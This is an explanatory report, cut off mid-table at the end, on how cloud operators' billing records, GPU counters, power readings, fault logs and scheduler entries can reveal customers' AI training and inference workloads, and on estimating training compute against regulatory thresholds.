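# What cloud providers' routine GPU telemetry reveals about customers' AI workloads

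## What does a cloud operator record about a rented GPU?

Many companies that train or run AI models rent graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once, from a cloud operator such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or CoreWeave. The operator collects measurements and logs on these GPUs, called operational telemetry, to keep the machines powered, connected and in repair, and to bill customers correctly. Contracts protect customer content, meaning the data, code and models that customers place on the machines, much more strictly than this telemetry.

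Different workloads leave different traces in a GPU's telemetry, but it is unclear how much of an AI project an operator could reconstruct from those traces alone.

### Instances, nodes and arithmetic

Cloud operators price GPUs by the instance, a virtual or physical server with one or more GPUs attached. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances*, for example, lists the p5.48xlarge with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, 640 GB of GPU memory and a network connection of 3,200 gigabits per second. A physical server typically holds eight GPUs, so an instance of this type amounts to a whole server, or node. Nodes that can work together on one task form a cluster, and AWS offers clusters of up to 20,000 of these GPUs. Operators bill in instance-hours, where one instance-hour is one instance allocated to one customer for one hour.

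AI customers use the hardware for two broad purposes, training and inference. Training passes a large dataset through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. A big training run tends to occupy many GPUs at a fairly even load for weeks, while inference load usually rises and falls with user activity.

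Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. One such calculation on numbers in floating-point format is a FLOP, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Hardware has a peak rate, which for an eight-GPU H100 server AWS puts at 8,000 teraFLOP (8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) expresses how far short:

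MFU = FLOP the model needs ÷ (peak FLOP per second × seconds elapsed)

A server that performs 3,200 teraFLOP of a model's necessary arithmetic each second therefore has an MFU of 40 percent. An operator cannot measure this figure directly, because the numerator depends on the design of a model the operator does not see.

The operator can read GPU utilization, the share of a sampling period in which at least one program was running on the GPU, however little of the chip it used. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) gives an extreme case from work on monitoring a university cluster, in which a job that occupies one of the 108 processing blocks on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, can still register as 100 percent utilization. Policy papers often use "utilization" for the share of peak performance, a much stronger measure, so the two are easy to confuse.

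### An example customer

A hypothetical customer rents 256 nodes of eight H100s, 2,048 GPUs in all, for 30 days. This size is realistic, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, also eight to a node, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 shares the H100's basic architecture, but NVIDIA cut the speed of the links between GPUs inside a node from 900 to 400 GB per second for regulatory compliance, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek's run took 56 days, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts its GPU count at about an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. The example customer therefore has enough hardware for a serious model, though its order would fill only about a tenth of the largest H100 cluster that AWS advertises.

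The order doesn't show what the GPUs are for. The customer might use them all month for one training run, for dozens of small experiments, or to answer users' queries. The work might not involve AI at all, since AWS also markets these instances for weather forecasting and seismic analysis. The aim here is to work out what the operator could conclude about this customer from each kind of record.

### Five kinds of record

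The sample entries below follow real formats but are fictional, except for the wording of the fault message. They all come from one bad afternoon in the example customer's month.

Billing records exist so that the right account pays the right amount. The fields in AWS's *Line item details* include the account, the type of usage, its start and end, the amount, the zone of the data center and, optionally, an identifier for the particular instance:

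```
account=440012345678  usage=USW2-BoxUsage:p5.48xlarge  amount=1
zone=us-west-2a  resource=i-0c4e17a9  
start=2026-11-09T17:00:00Z  end=2026-11-09T18:00:00Z
```

At one line per instance per hour, the 30 days produce 184,320 lines. A line looks the same whether the server was computing hard or sitting idle during that hour.

GPU counters fill in some of what happened during the hour. Operators use them to spot hardware that is slow, overheating or unused, and to judge how much more to buy. NVIDIA supplies a basic interface for reading them, NVML, and a fuller data-center monitoring tool, DCGM. About two dozen measurements are on by default in the export software that NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* documents. They include utilization, memory in use, temperature, traffic between GPUs and the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. The counter that would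 expose the job using one block in 108 ships switched off. A sample from the fourth GPU (numbering starts at zero) in one of the customer's nodes might read:

```
DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL{gpu="3",hostname="node-017"} 99
DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE{gpu="3",hostname="node-017"} 0.44
```

In other words, some program was running on the GPU for 99 percent of the period, and the tensor cores were active for 44 percent of it. The cluster-management toolkit described in Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* takes such readings every 10 seconds by default. At that rate, a single counter yields about 530 million readings across the customer's GPUs in 30 days. Collecting this much data is not much of a burden. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) gathered a wide set of counters every second from 756 GPUs on an academic cluster for 31 days. The data came to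 162 GB, and the collecting software used less than 0.05 percent of processor time.

Power readings come both from the GPUs themselves and from equipment that meters whole servers. They help an operator control its electricity costs and stay within the limits of its circuits:

```
2026-11-09T17:02:50Z  node-017  gpu3=668W  server_input=8120W
```

They also help forecast demand. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) combines GPU power readings, taken every tenth of a second on a cluster of 224 nodes, with the cluster's scheduler logs. Changes in how many GPUs were allocated explained only 31 percent of the variance in power from one five-minute interval to the next. The rest came from changes inside jobs that were already running, so a power record contains much more information than a list of which GPUs were allocated.

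Fault logs tell the operator what to repair. When something goes wrong, NVIDIA's driver writes a numbered message, an Xid error, to the system log. The example in NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*, with a time and a node name added, looks like this:

```
2026-11-09T17:03:08Z  node-017
NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.
```

Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* describes how Google detects servers that have lost contact with a GPU and sends them for repair. The error codes Xid 13 and Xid 31 typically mean that the customer's program, rather than the hardware, caused the error by trying to use memory it wasn't allowed to access.

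The scheduler is the software that queues jobs and assigns them to nodes, and its entries let administrators share out a cluster and find out why a job died. An operator holds them only where it runs the scheduler on the customer's behalf. In Slurm, a widely used scheduler, the accounting fields that SchedMD, its developer, documents include the user, the job's name, the nodes and other resources it received, its start and end, its final state and the number of restarts:

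```
JobID=48213  User=svc-ml  JobName=run_07  NNodes=256
AllocTRES=gres/gpu=2048  Start=2026-11-03T06:12:40
End=2026-11-09T17:03:31  State=NODE_FAIL  Restarts=2
```

The last two entries show that one GPU failed and that, 23 seconds later, a job that had occupied all 256 nodes for over six days ended. Together, they give the operator good reason to think that the customer was using the whole cluster for a single task, though the operator can't tell from them what the task was. Joining records in this way is ordinary practice. Lei and colleagues, for example, used timestamps and GPU allocations to attribute each second of telemetry to a job. It can take some care, as in the data behind the load forecasts, where the GPU readings used US Eastern time and the scheduler used UTC, so the times had to be aligned before the records could be matched.

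### What operators collect and what they leave alone

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI policy, sorts these records differently. It divides the data that could be available to a provider into five categories, by how directly they reveal the substance of the customer's work. Hyperparameters, in the last row, are settings a developer chooses before training, such as how many examples the model processes at a time.

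| Category | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Billing-related technical information | Hardware the customer requested, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster-level technical information | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes |
| Node-level technical information | Activity of the GPU's cores, use of its memory bandwidth | Some do |
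| Workload-level technical information | Code, data, hyperparameters | No |

The evidence on what providers already collect comes from six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and from public material such as privacy policies. According to the interviews, providers often already collected cluster-level and node-level data, and used it to understand customers' workloads and tune their services. This is useful evidence from a small sample, but the paper is slightly inconsistent about node-level data. Its main table marks this data as "potentially" collected, while its appendix lists core and memory-bandwidth activity as already widely collected. The appendix also notes that such readings are hard to get on "bare-metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software.

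There is less doubt about the last row. Providers design their services so that they typically cannot retain or inspect a customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues say providers access them without permission only when necessary to keep the cluster healthy or when required by law.

The five kinds of record do not fit this scheme perfectly. Billing entries and GPU counters each have an obvious row. The table puts power at the cluster level, although a reading from a single GPU is also node-level data. Fault logs and scheduler entries have no row of their own. Scheduler entries are harder to place because Slurm can store the full command that launched a job, and a developer may well type hyperparameters into that command. The administrative log would then contain workload-level information, even though nobody had inspected the workload.

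### Why outsiders took an interest

A government that wants to apply special rules to very large training runs needs a way to detect them. Otherwise it depends largely on what developers choose to report. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States make cloud providers verify the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks must, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They pointed out that providers already bill by the chip-hour, and that anyone can convert chip-hours into an approximate number of operations.

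Heim and colleagues took this further the following year, and the idea of inferring AI activity from ordinary cloud records largely starts with their paper. They argued that providers could use non-confidential information, most of which they already had, to identify a workload's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and to measure how much compute it consumed. They called the first task workload classification and the second compute accounting. For classification, they relied on other groups' experiments, mostly with workloads much smaller than a frontier training run, and judged it "likely feasible" for large-scale work. Researchers have since begun to test the claim directly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), for example, describes a classifier trained on more than 1,400 labeled telemetry records, some of them from training jobs disguised as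 other work.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds it uncertain whether dangerous misuse of a model would produce inference patterns unusual enough for a provider to notice. It also cites the objection that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. The doubt about detecting misuse seems right, but it concerns what people do with a finished model. The records have a better chance of showing simpler facts, such as whether 2,048 GPUs spent a month training a model.

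Competitors, like regulators, have a reason to look at this telemetry. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) warns operators against sharing detailed telemetry freely with one another, arguing that power profiles reveal training schedules and model sizes. Even if power profiles revealed only the schedules, that would matter commercially. A rival who saw the example customer's power draw hold steady for weeks and then drop could guess that a long run had ended, and might start watching for a new model.

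## How do the readings reach the operator?

Every GPU counter comes from circuits on the chip that sense temperature and power or count clock cycles. The driver, the program through which an operating system controls the GPU, reads those circuits, and NVML and DCGM get their figures from the driver. Collecting a full set of counters therefore requires running software in the same operating system as the driver. On a rented server, the customer often controls that operating system, in which case the operator needs either the customer's cooperation or a way to measure the GPU from outside.

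Four routes lead from a GPU to an operator's database. The intervals below are typical rather than fixed.

| Route | What it can read | How often | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the customer's system | Nearly everything NVML and DCGM offer, plus fault messages and software versions | Every second to every minute | Yes |
| Operator's host software | Processor, disk and network use; GPU counters only if the host runs the driver | About every minute | No |
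| Server's management controller | Temperature, power, hardware faults, sometimes GPU activity | Every few seconds to every minute | No |
| Rack and building power meters | Total power of one server, a rack or a whole hall | Every few seconds to every 15 minutes | No |

Engineers call readings out-of-band if they come from the management controller or the power equipment, and so need no software in the customer's system. In-band readings come from an agent inside that system.

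### Agents in the customer's system

For GPU metrics, AWS relies on an agent, a small background program that reads counters at intervals and sends them somewhere. According to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, a customer who wants these metrics in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, has to run the CloudWatch agent on a server with NVIDIA's driver installed and add a section for NVIDIA GPUs to the agent's configuration. AWS's instructions for capturing Xid errors, which are GPU fault messages, use the same agent to forward a log file from inside the instance. The message that a GPU had fallen off the bus at 17:03 would therefore stay on node-017 unless the example customer had set up the forwarding, and AWS would have to detect the failure some other way.

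Customers have a financial reason not to send their GPU readings to CloudWatch. The ready-made setup in AWS's *CloudWatch solution* publishes 17 metrics per GPU, and AWS charges for each as a custom metric, so the example customer would pay for 34,816 metrics. A company of that size might well prefer to run its own monitoring and keep the readings to itself.

AWS has made collection easier in some of its more managed services, but customers still choose whether to turn it on. On ECS Managed Instances, where AWS manages the servers that run a customer's containers (programs packaged with everything they need), GPU metrics appear once the customer enables Container Insights, according to *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (AWS, 2026).

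Google Cloud's defaults depend on what the customer rents, according to *GCE GPU monitoring guide*, a post by two Google engineers. On an ordinary virtual machine with GPUs, Google Cloud gets NVML readings through its Ops Agent, which the customer installs. DCGM collection comes preconfigured on Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs containers, and Cluster Toolkit, which sets up whole clusters. The preconfigured software is also an agent, and a customer who administers the machine can normally remove it, but most customers probably never do.

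Google also collects data from inside the customer's job. Training on many GPUs usually relies on NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between them, and Google supplies an add-on called CoMMA that records how those exchanges go. Google uses the results to find stragglers, servers that keep running but slow down the whole job. abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar list this telemetry as out-of-band, presumably because it comes out through the same interface as Google's infrastructure metrics. But because CoMMA runs inside the job, the customer has some control over it. Recent versions send a heartbeat by default, a regular signal that a workload is still running, and Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* gives the setting that turns it off.

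The same documentation describes a metric that would leave an operator with much less to infer. It counts the seconds a workload spends on productive steps, such as the forward and backward passes of training. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights, is not part of inference. Google can produce this metric only after the customer sets up monitoring for the workload, and a customer who does that for a training job has more or less told Google what the job is.

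### Why host software usually cannot read the GPU

An operator that rents out virtual machines runs a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server among them. The hypervisor schedules each virtual machine's processor time, so it can measure processor use from outside the machine. Google Cloud publishes this measurement. *GCP Compute Metrics*, a copy of Google's metric descriptions from the monitoring company Observe, notes that it can differ from the figure reported by monitoring software inside the machine.

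In AI servers, the operator usually passes each GPU straight through to the virtual machine to keep it fast. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct control of the whole device, and the customer's operating system loads NVIDIA's driver, which sends commands to the chip without going through the hypervisor. The host has no working driver for the GPU, so NVML can't query it from there. The operator still knows that the virtual machine is running and has eight GPUs attached, but it normally can't read their utilization, memory use or tensor core activity.

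This is the main limit on what an operator can learn from routine counters, and it is why AWS needs both an agent and a driver inside the instance. Bare-metal servers limit the operator in a similar way, because it has no host software on them.

The limit does not apply when the operator runs the operating system. In a managed cluster, the operator maintains the servers, the scheduler and the monitoring, while the customer submits jobs or containers. The operator's software runs alongside the driver and can read the same counters as any agent. The customer usually can't turn it off, because stopping a program on the host requires administrator rights that the operator keeps.

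### Measuring from outside

A GPU passed through to a customer is still connected to the rest of the server. Data-center servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to start, stop and diagnose the machine. The controller has its own connections to temperature and power sensors, including those on the GPUs, and it keeps working when the main system is off. These readings don't pass through the customer's software, so that software can't suppress them.

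Google Cloud collects many GPU metrics besides temperature and power without an agent. These include a measure of whether each GPU's processing blocks are active and a running total of the seconds the GPU has been busy. Other metrics count the bytes that servers send over the network, separating traffic within a group of neighboring servers from traffic between groups. This gives a rough idea of how widely a job has spread across the data center. On the recent A4X and A4X Max machines, the network switches also report byte counts, queue lengths and dropped packets.

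abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar say that Google takes such metrics "at the infrastructure layer", but not which component reads the GPU. Their guide applies to bare-metal servers as well as virtual machines, so the readings can't depend on a hypervisor. An operator with enough control over its server hardware can evidently get around part of the passthrough limit. It does not get around all of it, at least in what Google publishes, because memory in use and tensor-core activity are missing from the list of infrastructure metrics.

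Google offers these metrics on only five series of machines, and only for capacity that the customer has reserved. They are not available for spot machines, which Google sells at a discount and can take back when it needs them. One of the five series, A3 Mega, uses H100s. If the example customer had reserved 256 A3 Mega machines, Google Cloud would have power and busy time for all 2,048 GPUs with no agent installed. If the customer ran the same job on AWS without an agent, CloudWatch would show no GPU counters.

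However, all of this documentation describes what customers can see. Either company may collect more for its own engineers, so a reading's absence from the customer's dashboard is only weak evidence that the operator doesn't have it. AWS stores the readings that an agent sends to CloudWatch on its own computers, but it stores them for the customer's account, and whether its staff may look at them depends on the contract.

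Power meters are further from the chip. A meter on a rack's power supply measures the electricity going to the whole rack or, on better models, to each socket. A building meter covers everything on its circuit. Neither can measure a GPU separately from the fans and processors beside it, and a meter shared by several customers measures only their combined load. This matters little for the example customer, whose order would fill 64 racks at four nodes per rack, a common arrangement for H100 servers. The operator could add up the 64 rack readings to get the customer's total power draw without measuring any server. A customer with one node in a shared rack would be much harder to pick out unless the operator metered each socket.

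### Are workloads opaque to the operator?

Researchers seem to disagree about how much operators know about their customers' workloads. *Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2025) calls cloud workloads "largely opaque" to the platform that runs them. It says the platform typically receives only the type of virtual machine and perhaps a label, such as one saying that the operator may evict the machine when it needs the space. Many of the paper's authors work at Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, so they have good reason to know. But the providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often collected node-level data and used it to understand their customers' workloads.

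The two papers differ partly because they are about different services. Huang and colleagues write about cloud platforms in general, which usually sell virtual machines whose operating system belongs to the customer. Heim and colleagues asked about AI computing, where managed clusters are common. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates managed GPU clusters, partly using interviews with more than 200 users, and lists monitoring dashboards and health checks among what users expect from a provider. CoreWeave is in its top tier. A provider has to collect the readings to fill a GPU dashboard, so customers who expect one are in effect asking for the monitoring.

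The papers also mean different things by knowing about a workload. Huang and colleagues focus mainly on what a workload needs, such as how much downtime it can tolerate, and they propose a channel through which customers and the platform could exchange this information. They don't claim that the platform lacks measurements, and they mention that it passes telemetry from virtual machines back to customers. An operator could have a month of power readings for the example customer and still not know whether a two-hour interruption would matter.

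I expect the "opaque" description to be most accurate for a virtual machine with passed-through GPUs and no agent, and the interviews to be most accurate for managed clusters. Six interviews are too few to show how common each arrangement is. For a particular customer, knowing who administers the operating system allows a good first guess at what the operator can read.

### Fleet Intelligence

The GPU's manufacturer may also receive telemetry. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that uses an agent on GPU servers. The agent is in-band, so it too has to run where the driver runs.

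NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists an inventory of the machine among the data the agent gathers, including its public and private IP addresses, each GPU's serial number, and the operating system and driver versions. The agent also streams readings, including GPU utilization, memory in use, power, traffic between GPUs and counts of Xid errors. It records tensor-core activity separately for different number formats, and NVIDIA recommends the integer counter for analyzing inference on models compressed to low-precision numbers. An operator with this feed would have most of the counters that researchers use to classify workloads.

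The readings go to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the customer views them on a dashboard. By default, the agent sends data once a minute and updates its inventory once an hour, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. At that rate, the example customer's 256 nodes would send about 11 million transmissions in 30 days. The default retention period in NVIDIA's *Settings* is 365 days, so the readings would outlast the rental by most of a year unless someone shortened that period.

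Whoever runs the agent has a good deal of control over it. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code, and the agent can write to local files instead of sending data out. An administrator can also turn off groups of measurements. The sample settings in NVIDIA's documentation exclude the profiling group, which, judging by its name, should contain the tensor-core counters.

The cloud operator doesn't necessarily get the data. NVIDIA offers the service to tenants as well as to GPU owners and operators, and a tenant that runs the agent can decide whether to share the results with its provider, as NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains. A provider with access can set its own alerts on the tenant's machines, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. NVIDIA also plans to gather anonymous fault signals from all installations to predict failures.

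When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it described an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for keeping GPUs running and said its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. The general release followed in May 2026. By early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg.

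On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for all non-US neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The stated aim is to combat smuggling by letting these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia says his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

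Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say which GPU generations the rule covers, what happens to a provider that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but the share of NVIDIA's installed base can't be calculated without a total.

The main privacy question for customers is whether the requirement covers the activity readings. Serial numbers and network addresses help establish which chip is where, but tensor-core activity adds nothing to that. If NVIDIA needs only the inventory, a neocloud could switch off the rest. If NVIDIA insists on the default settings, it will hold minute-by-minute activity records for the neocloud's customers. It is also unclear how a neocloud would comply on servers whose operating system belongs to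 the tenant, since it couldn't install the agent there without the tenant's help.

The tool has limits even for its stated purpose. NVIDIA says attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The example customer's H100s are older, so their agent could report serial numbers, but without that proof. Voltgrid News also relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that locating a chip by timing its signals is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and this method can't identify who is using the chip.

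### Joining the records

These readings are less useful if they sit in separate systems. On October 22, 2026, NVIDIA announced Minerva, a product for this problem. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Minerva combines telemetry from GPUs, networking, storage, schedulers and workloads, and builds a map that links each running job to the hardware underneath it. Minerva then groups related alerts into a single incident with a likely cause. The cloud company IREN already runs it, and Lambda, IBM and Tesla are among those that plan to.

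Minerva is designed to connect events such as the example customer's GPU fault and the job failure that followed, so that engineers don't have to match the logs. NVIDIA built it to find failing parts, but the same map could show which GPUs a job used, how heavily they communicated and how the job used storage. This should make it much easier to reconstruct what a customer was doing if the operator runs the scheduler. If the customer runs its own scheduler inside its virtual machines, the operator may still see the network and storage traffic but won't have a job record to match it with.

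## What do billing records show by themselves?

Cloud providers have billing records for every rented GPU, even on bare-metal servers, because they must bill customers even when they have no agent in the customer's system and no readings from outside it. Heim and colleagues consider these records "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter. The records show how much hardware a customer had and for how long. Providers can use them to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, but usually can't tell what the computation was for.

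### What a GPU bill contains

AWS and Google Cloud both let customers export their bills as tables with hourly rows. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* describes a table with up to 125 columns, and Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* describes a similar one. The fields that matter most for a GPU rental are below, and AWS's *Product details* explains many of the AWS ones.

| Information | AWS field | Google Cloud field |
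|---|---|---|
| Type of machine | `instanceType`, plus `gpu` for the number of GPUs | `machine_spec` |
| Identity of the machine | `ResourceId` | `resource.global_name` |
| Location | `region`, `AvailabilityZone` | `location.region`, `location.zone` |
| Start and end of use | `UsageStartDate`, `UsageEndDate` | `usage_start_time`, `usage_end_time` |
| Terms of purchase | `PurchaseOption`, `LineItemType` | `consumption_model`, `subscription` |
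| Whether reserved capacity was in use | `capacity_reservation_status` | `is_unused_reservation` |
| Network speed | `networkPerformance` | None, but it follows from the machine type |
| Data transfer | `fromLocation`, `toLocation`, `UsageAmount` | `sku.description`, `usage.amount` |

The operator can find the size of the example customer's cluster by counting the distinct machine identifiers in any one hour. There are 256, and each machine has eight GPUs, so the cluster has 2,048 GPUs. A monthly total has to account for corrections and late usage. When Google Cloud corrects a charge, it leaves the old row in place, adds a negative row to cancel it and may add a third row with the right amount. Usage that arrives late can appear on the following month's invoice, so an estimate of one month's computation should select rows by usage time, not invoice month.

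The dollar total is a worse guide to a customer's GPU count than the GPU-hours are, because big customers negotiate discounts. Google Cloud's export contains both the list price and the discounted price. At $5 per GPU-hour, the example customer would pay about $7.4 million, but someone who saw only that total and guessed a price of $2.50 would estimate twice as many GPUs as the customer used.

Bills can also show when a customer paid for reserved capacity but ran no instance on it. In November 2025, AWS (2025) began to label charges for reserved capacity as Reserved, Used or Unused, hour by hour. Google Cloud also flags unused reservations, and the FinOps Foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status* defines an equivalent field in a billing format that providers can share. If the example customer had reserved its capacity and launched everything two days late, 12,288 of its 184,320 instance-hours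 would be unused, and the operator could subtract them. Once an instance is running, its hours count as used even if its GPUs are idle for the rest of the month.

### What the type of reservation adds

AWS's *Capacity reservation columns* distinguishes ordinary reservations from Capacity Blocks for ML, which give the customer GPU instances for a fixed period. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* gives limits of 64 instances per block and 256 across several blocks, so the example customer's order would just fit. A block lasts one to 14 days or a multiple of seven days, so the customer would need two sets of bookings to get exactly 30 days, for example 28 days followed by two.

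A Capacity Block also implies a fast network. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, the instances in a block sit close together on a "non-blocking" network, designed to let all the machines communicate at full speed at once. The operator can therefore infer, without measuring any traffic, that the machines in a block can work together on one training run. However, AWS describes this placement for instances inside a block, and the example customer would have four blocks running at any time. If those blocks were far apart, a run that needed the fast network would be limited to the 512 GPUs in one block, a quarter of what the bill suggests. Someone with only the bill can't check how far apart the blocks are, though AWS can.

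A charge labeled "for ML" is probably for AI work, but the label reveals little about what kind. AWS (2026) advertises reservations with this label for short pre-training runs, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), prototyping and surges in inference demand.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Compute accounting, the estimation of how much computation a customer used, starts from one formula:

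C = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilization

The bill gives the number of GPUs and the seconds billed. The peak rate comes from the chip's specifications. For the type of H100 in these servers, the "dense" peak is about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which AWS rounds up slightly to 8,000 teraFLOP per eight-GPU server. NVIDIA also advertises a rate twice as high, but it applies only when the chip can skip zeros in a certain pattern, and using it by mistake would double the estimate.

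With utilization set at 100 percent, the example customer's budget for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, is:

2,048 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

At 40 percent, a common assumption for large training runs, the budget is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

A rule of thumb translates this into a model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, the forward pass needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass needs about twice as much, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official EU example that fits this rule, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>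 FLOP. By the same rule, 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens. The same compute would also train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50 trillion tokens, because it limits only the product of parameters and tokens.

Utilization is the weakest part of the estimate, because the bill is the same whatever the utilization. Another EU example in the same article gives 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for 370,000 hours on H100s, or about 49 percent of the 16-bit peak. Heim and colleagues use 34 percent in one of their calculations. The number format matters even more, since an H100's peak roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training.

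| Assumed utilization | FLOP at 16-bit | Tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model | FLOP at 8-bit | Tokens for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 trillion |
| 34% | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.3 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.5 trillion |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 trillion | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 trillion |
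| 50% | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.3 trillion | 5.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 12.5 trillion |

The figures in the 8-bit columns are probably somewhat too high, because developers usually keep part of the arithmetic at higher precision. Even so, two analysts with the same bill could reasonably reach estimates that differ by a factor of three or four.

### Allocation and measured use

A bill alone supports only what Heim and colleagues call a "theoretical" estimate, which is based on the hardware the customer had and an assumed utilization. An "empirical" estimate replaces that assumption with measurements, such as counts of operations on the chip or traffic to its memory. Reported GPU utilization is too crude to replace it.

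The theoretical estimate is an upper bound on the compute used by any single workload because it assigns the whole compute budget to that workload. If the customer spent a third of the month on tests, the main run used at most two thirds of the total. An empirical estimate is also an upper bound, because some of the operations it counts may belong to other work, but it is usually tighter.

But the bound depends on the assumed utilization and number format. The example customer could have exceeded 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because an efficient team might reach 50 percent utilization. A safe ceiling assumes 100 percent of peak throughput in the fastest format the customer could plausibly have used, which gives about 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 8-bit.

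Even this loose ceiling can rule out some training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The example customer could have passed that threshold in its 30 days only by running at 8-bit precision with almost perfect efficiency, which nobody achieves. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent efficiency, it would need about 143 days. The bill therefore shows that the customer didn't train such a model from scratch on this cluster in this month. It can't show that the customer did train a smaller model. The customer could pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, one of the EU's criteria for a general-purpose model, in about a day and a half, but it could also have spent the whole month on something else.

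A bill is more informative when compared with the developer's own statement. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include one method of estimating training compute from hardware and another from the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared figures by whether different methods agree. Suppose the example customer declares a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training it on the billed hardware would take 40 percent utilization, which is believable. With 1 trillion tokens, utilization would be only 8 percent, and most of the month's computation probably went elsewhere. With 15 trillion, training would require 120 percent of the 16-bit peak, so the customer must have used 8-bit arithmetic or more hardware than this bill covers.

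### How many H100s does it take to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold had already shaped much of the research on cloud oversight. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization to reach it. Using the dense 16-bit peak, the calculation is:

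10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 38,000 GPUs

This is more than a third lower. Heim and colleagues don't give the peak speed they used, but it would have to be about 630 trillion FLOP per second to produce 60,000 GPUs. They may instead have used a different duration, since 60 days rather than 90 gives 57,000 GPUs, which rounds to 60,000.

An earlier estimate is easier to check because it specifies 16-bit arithmetic. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US export-control agency, puts the requirement at 48,000 or more H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. That result fits the peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

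| Peak FLOP per second | Days | Utilization | H100s needed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
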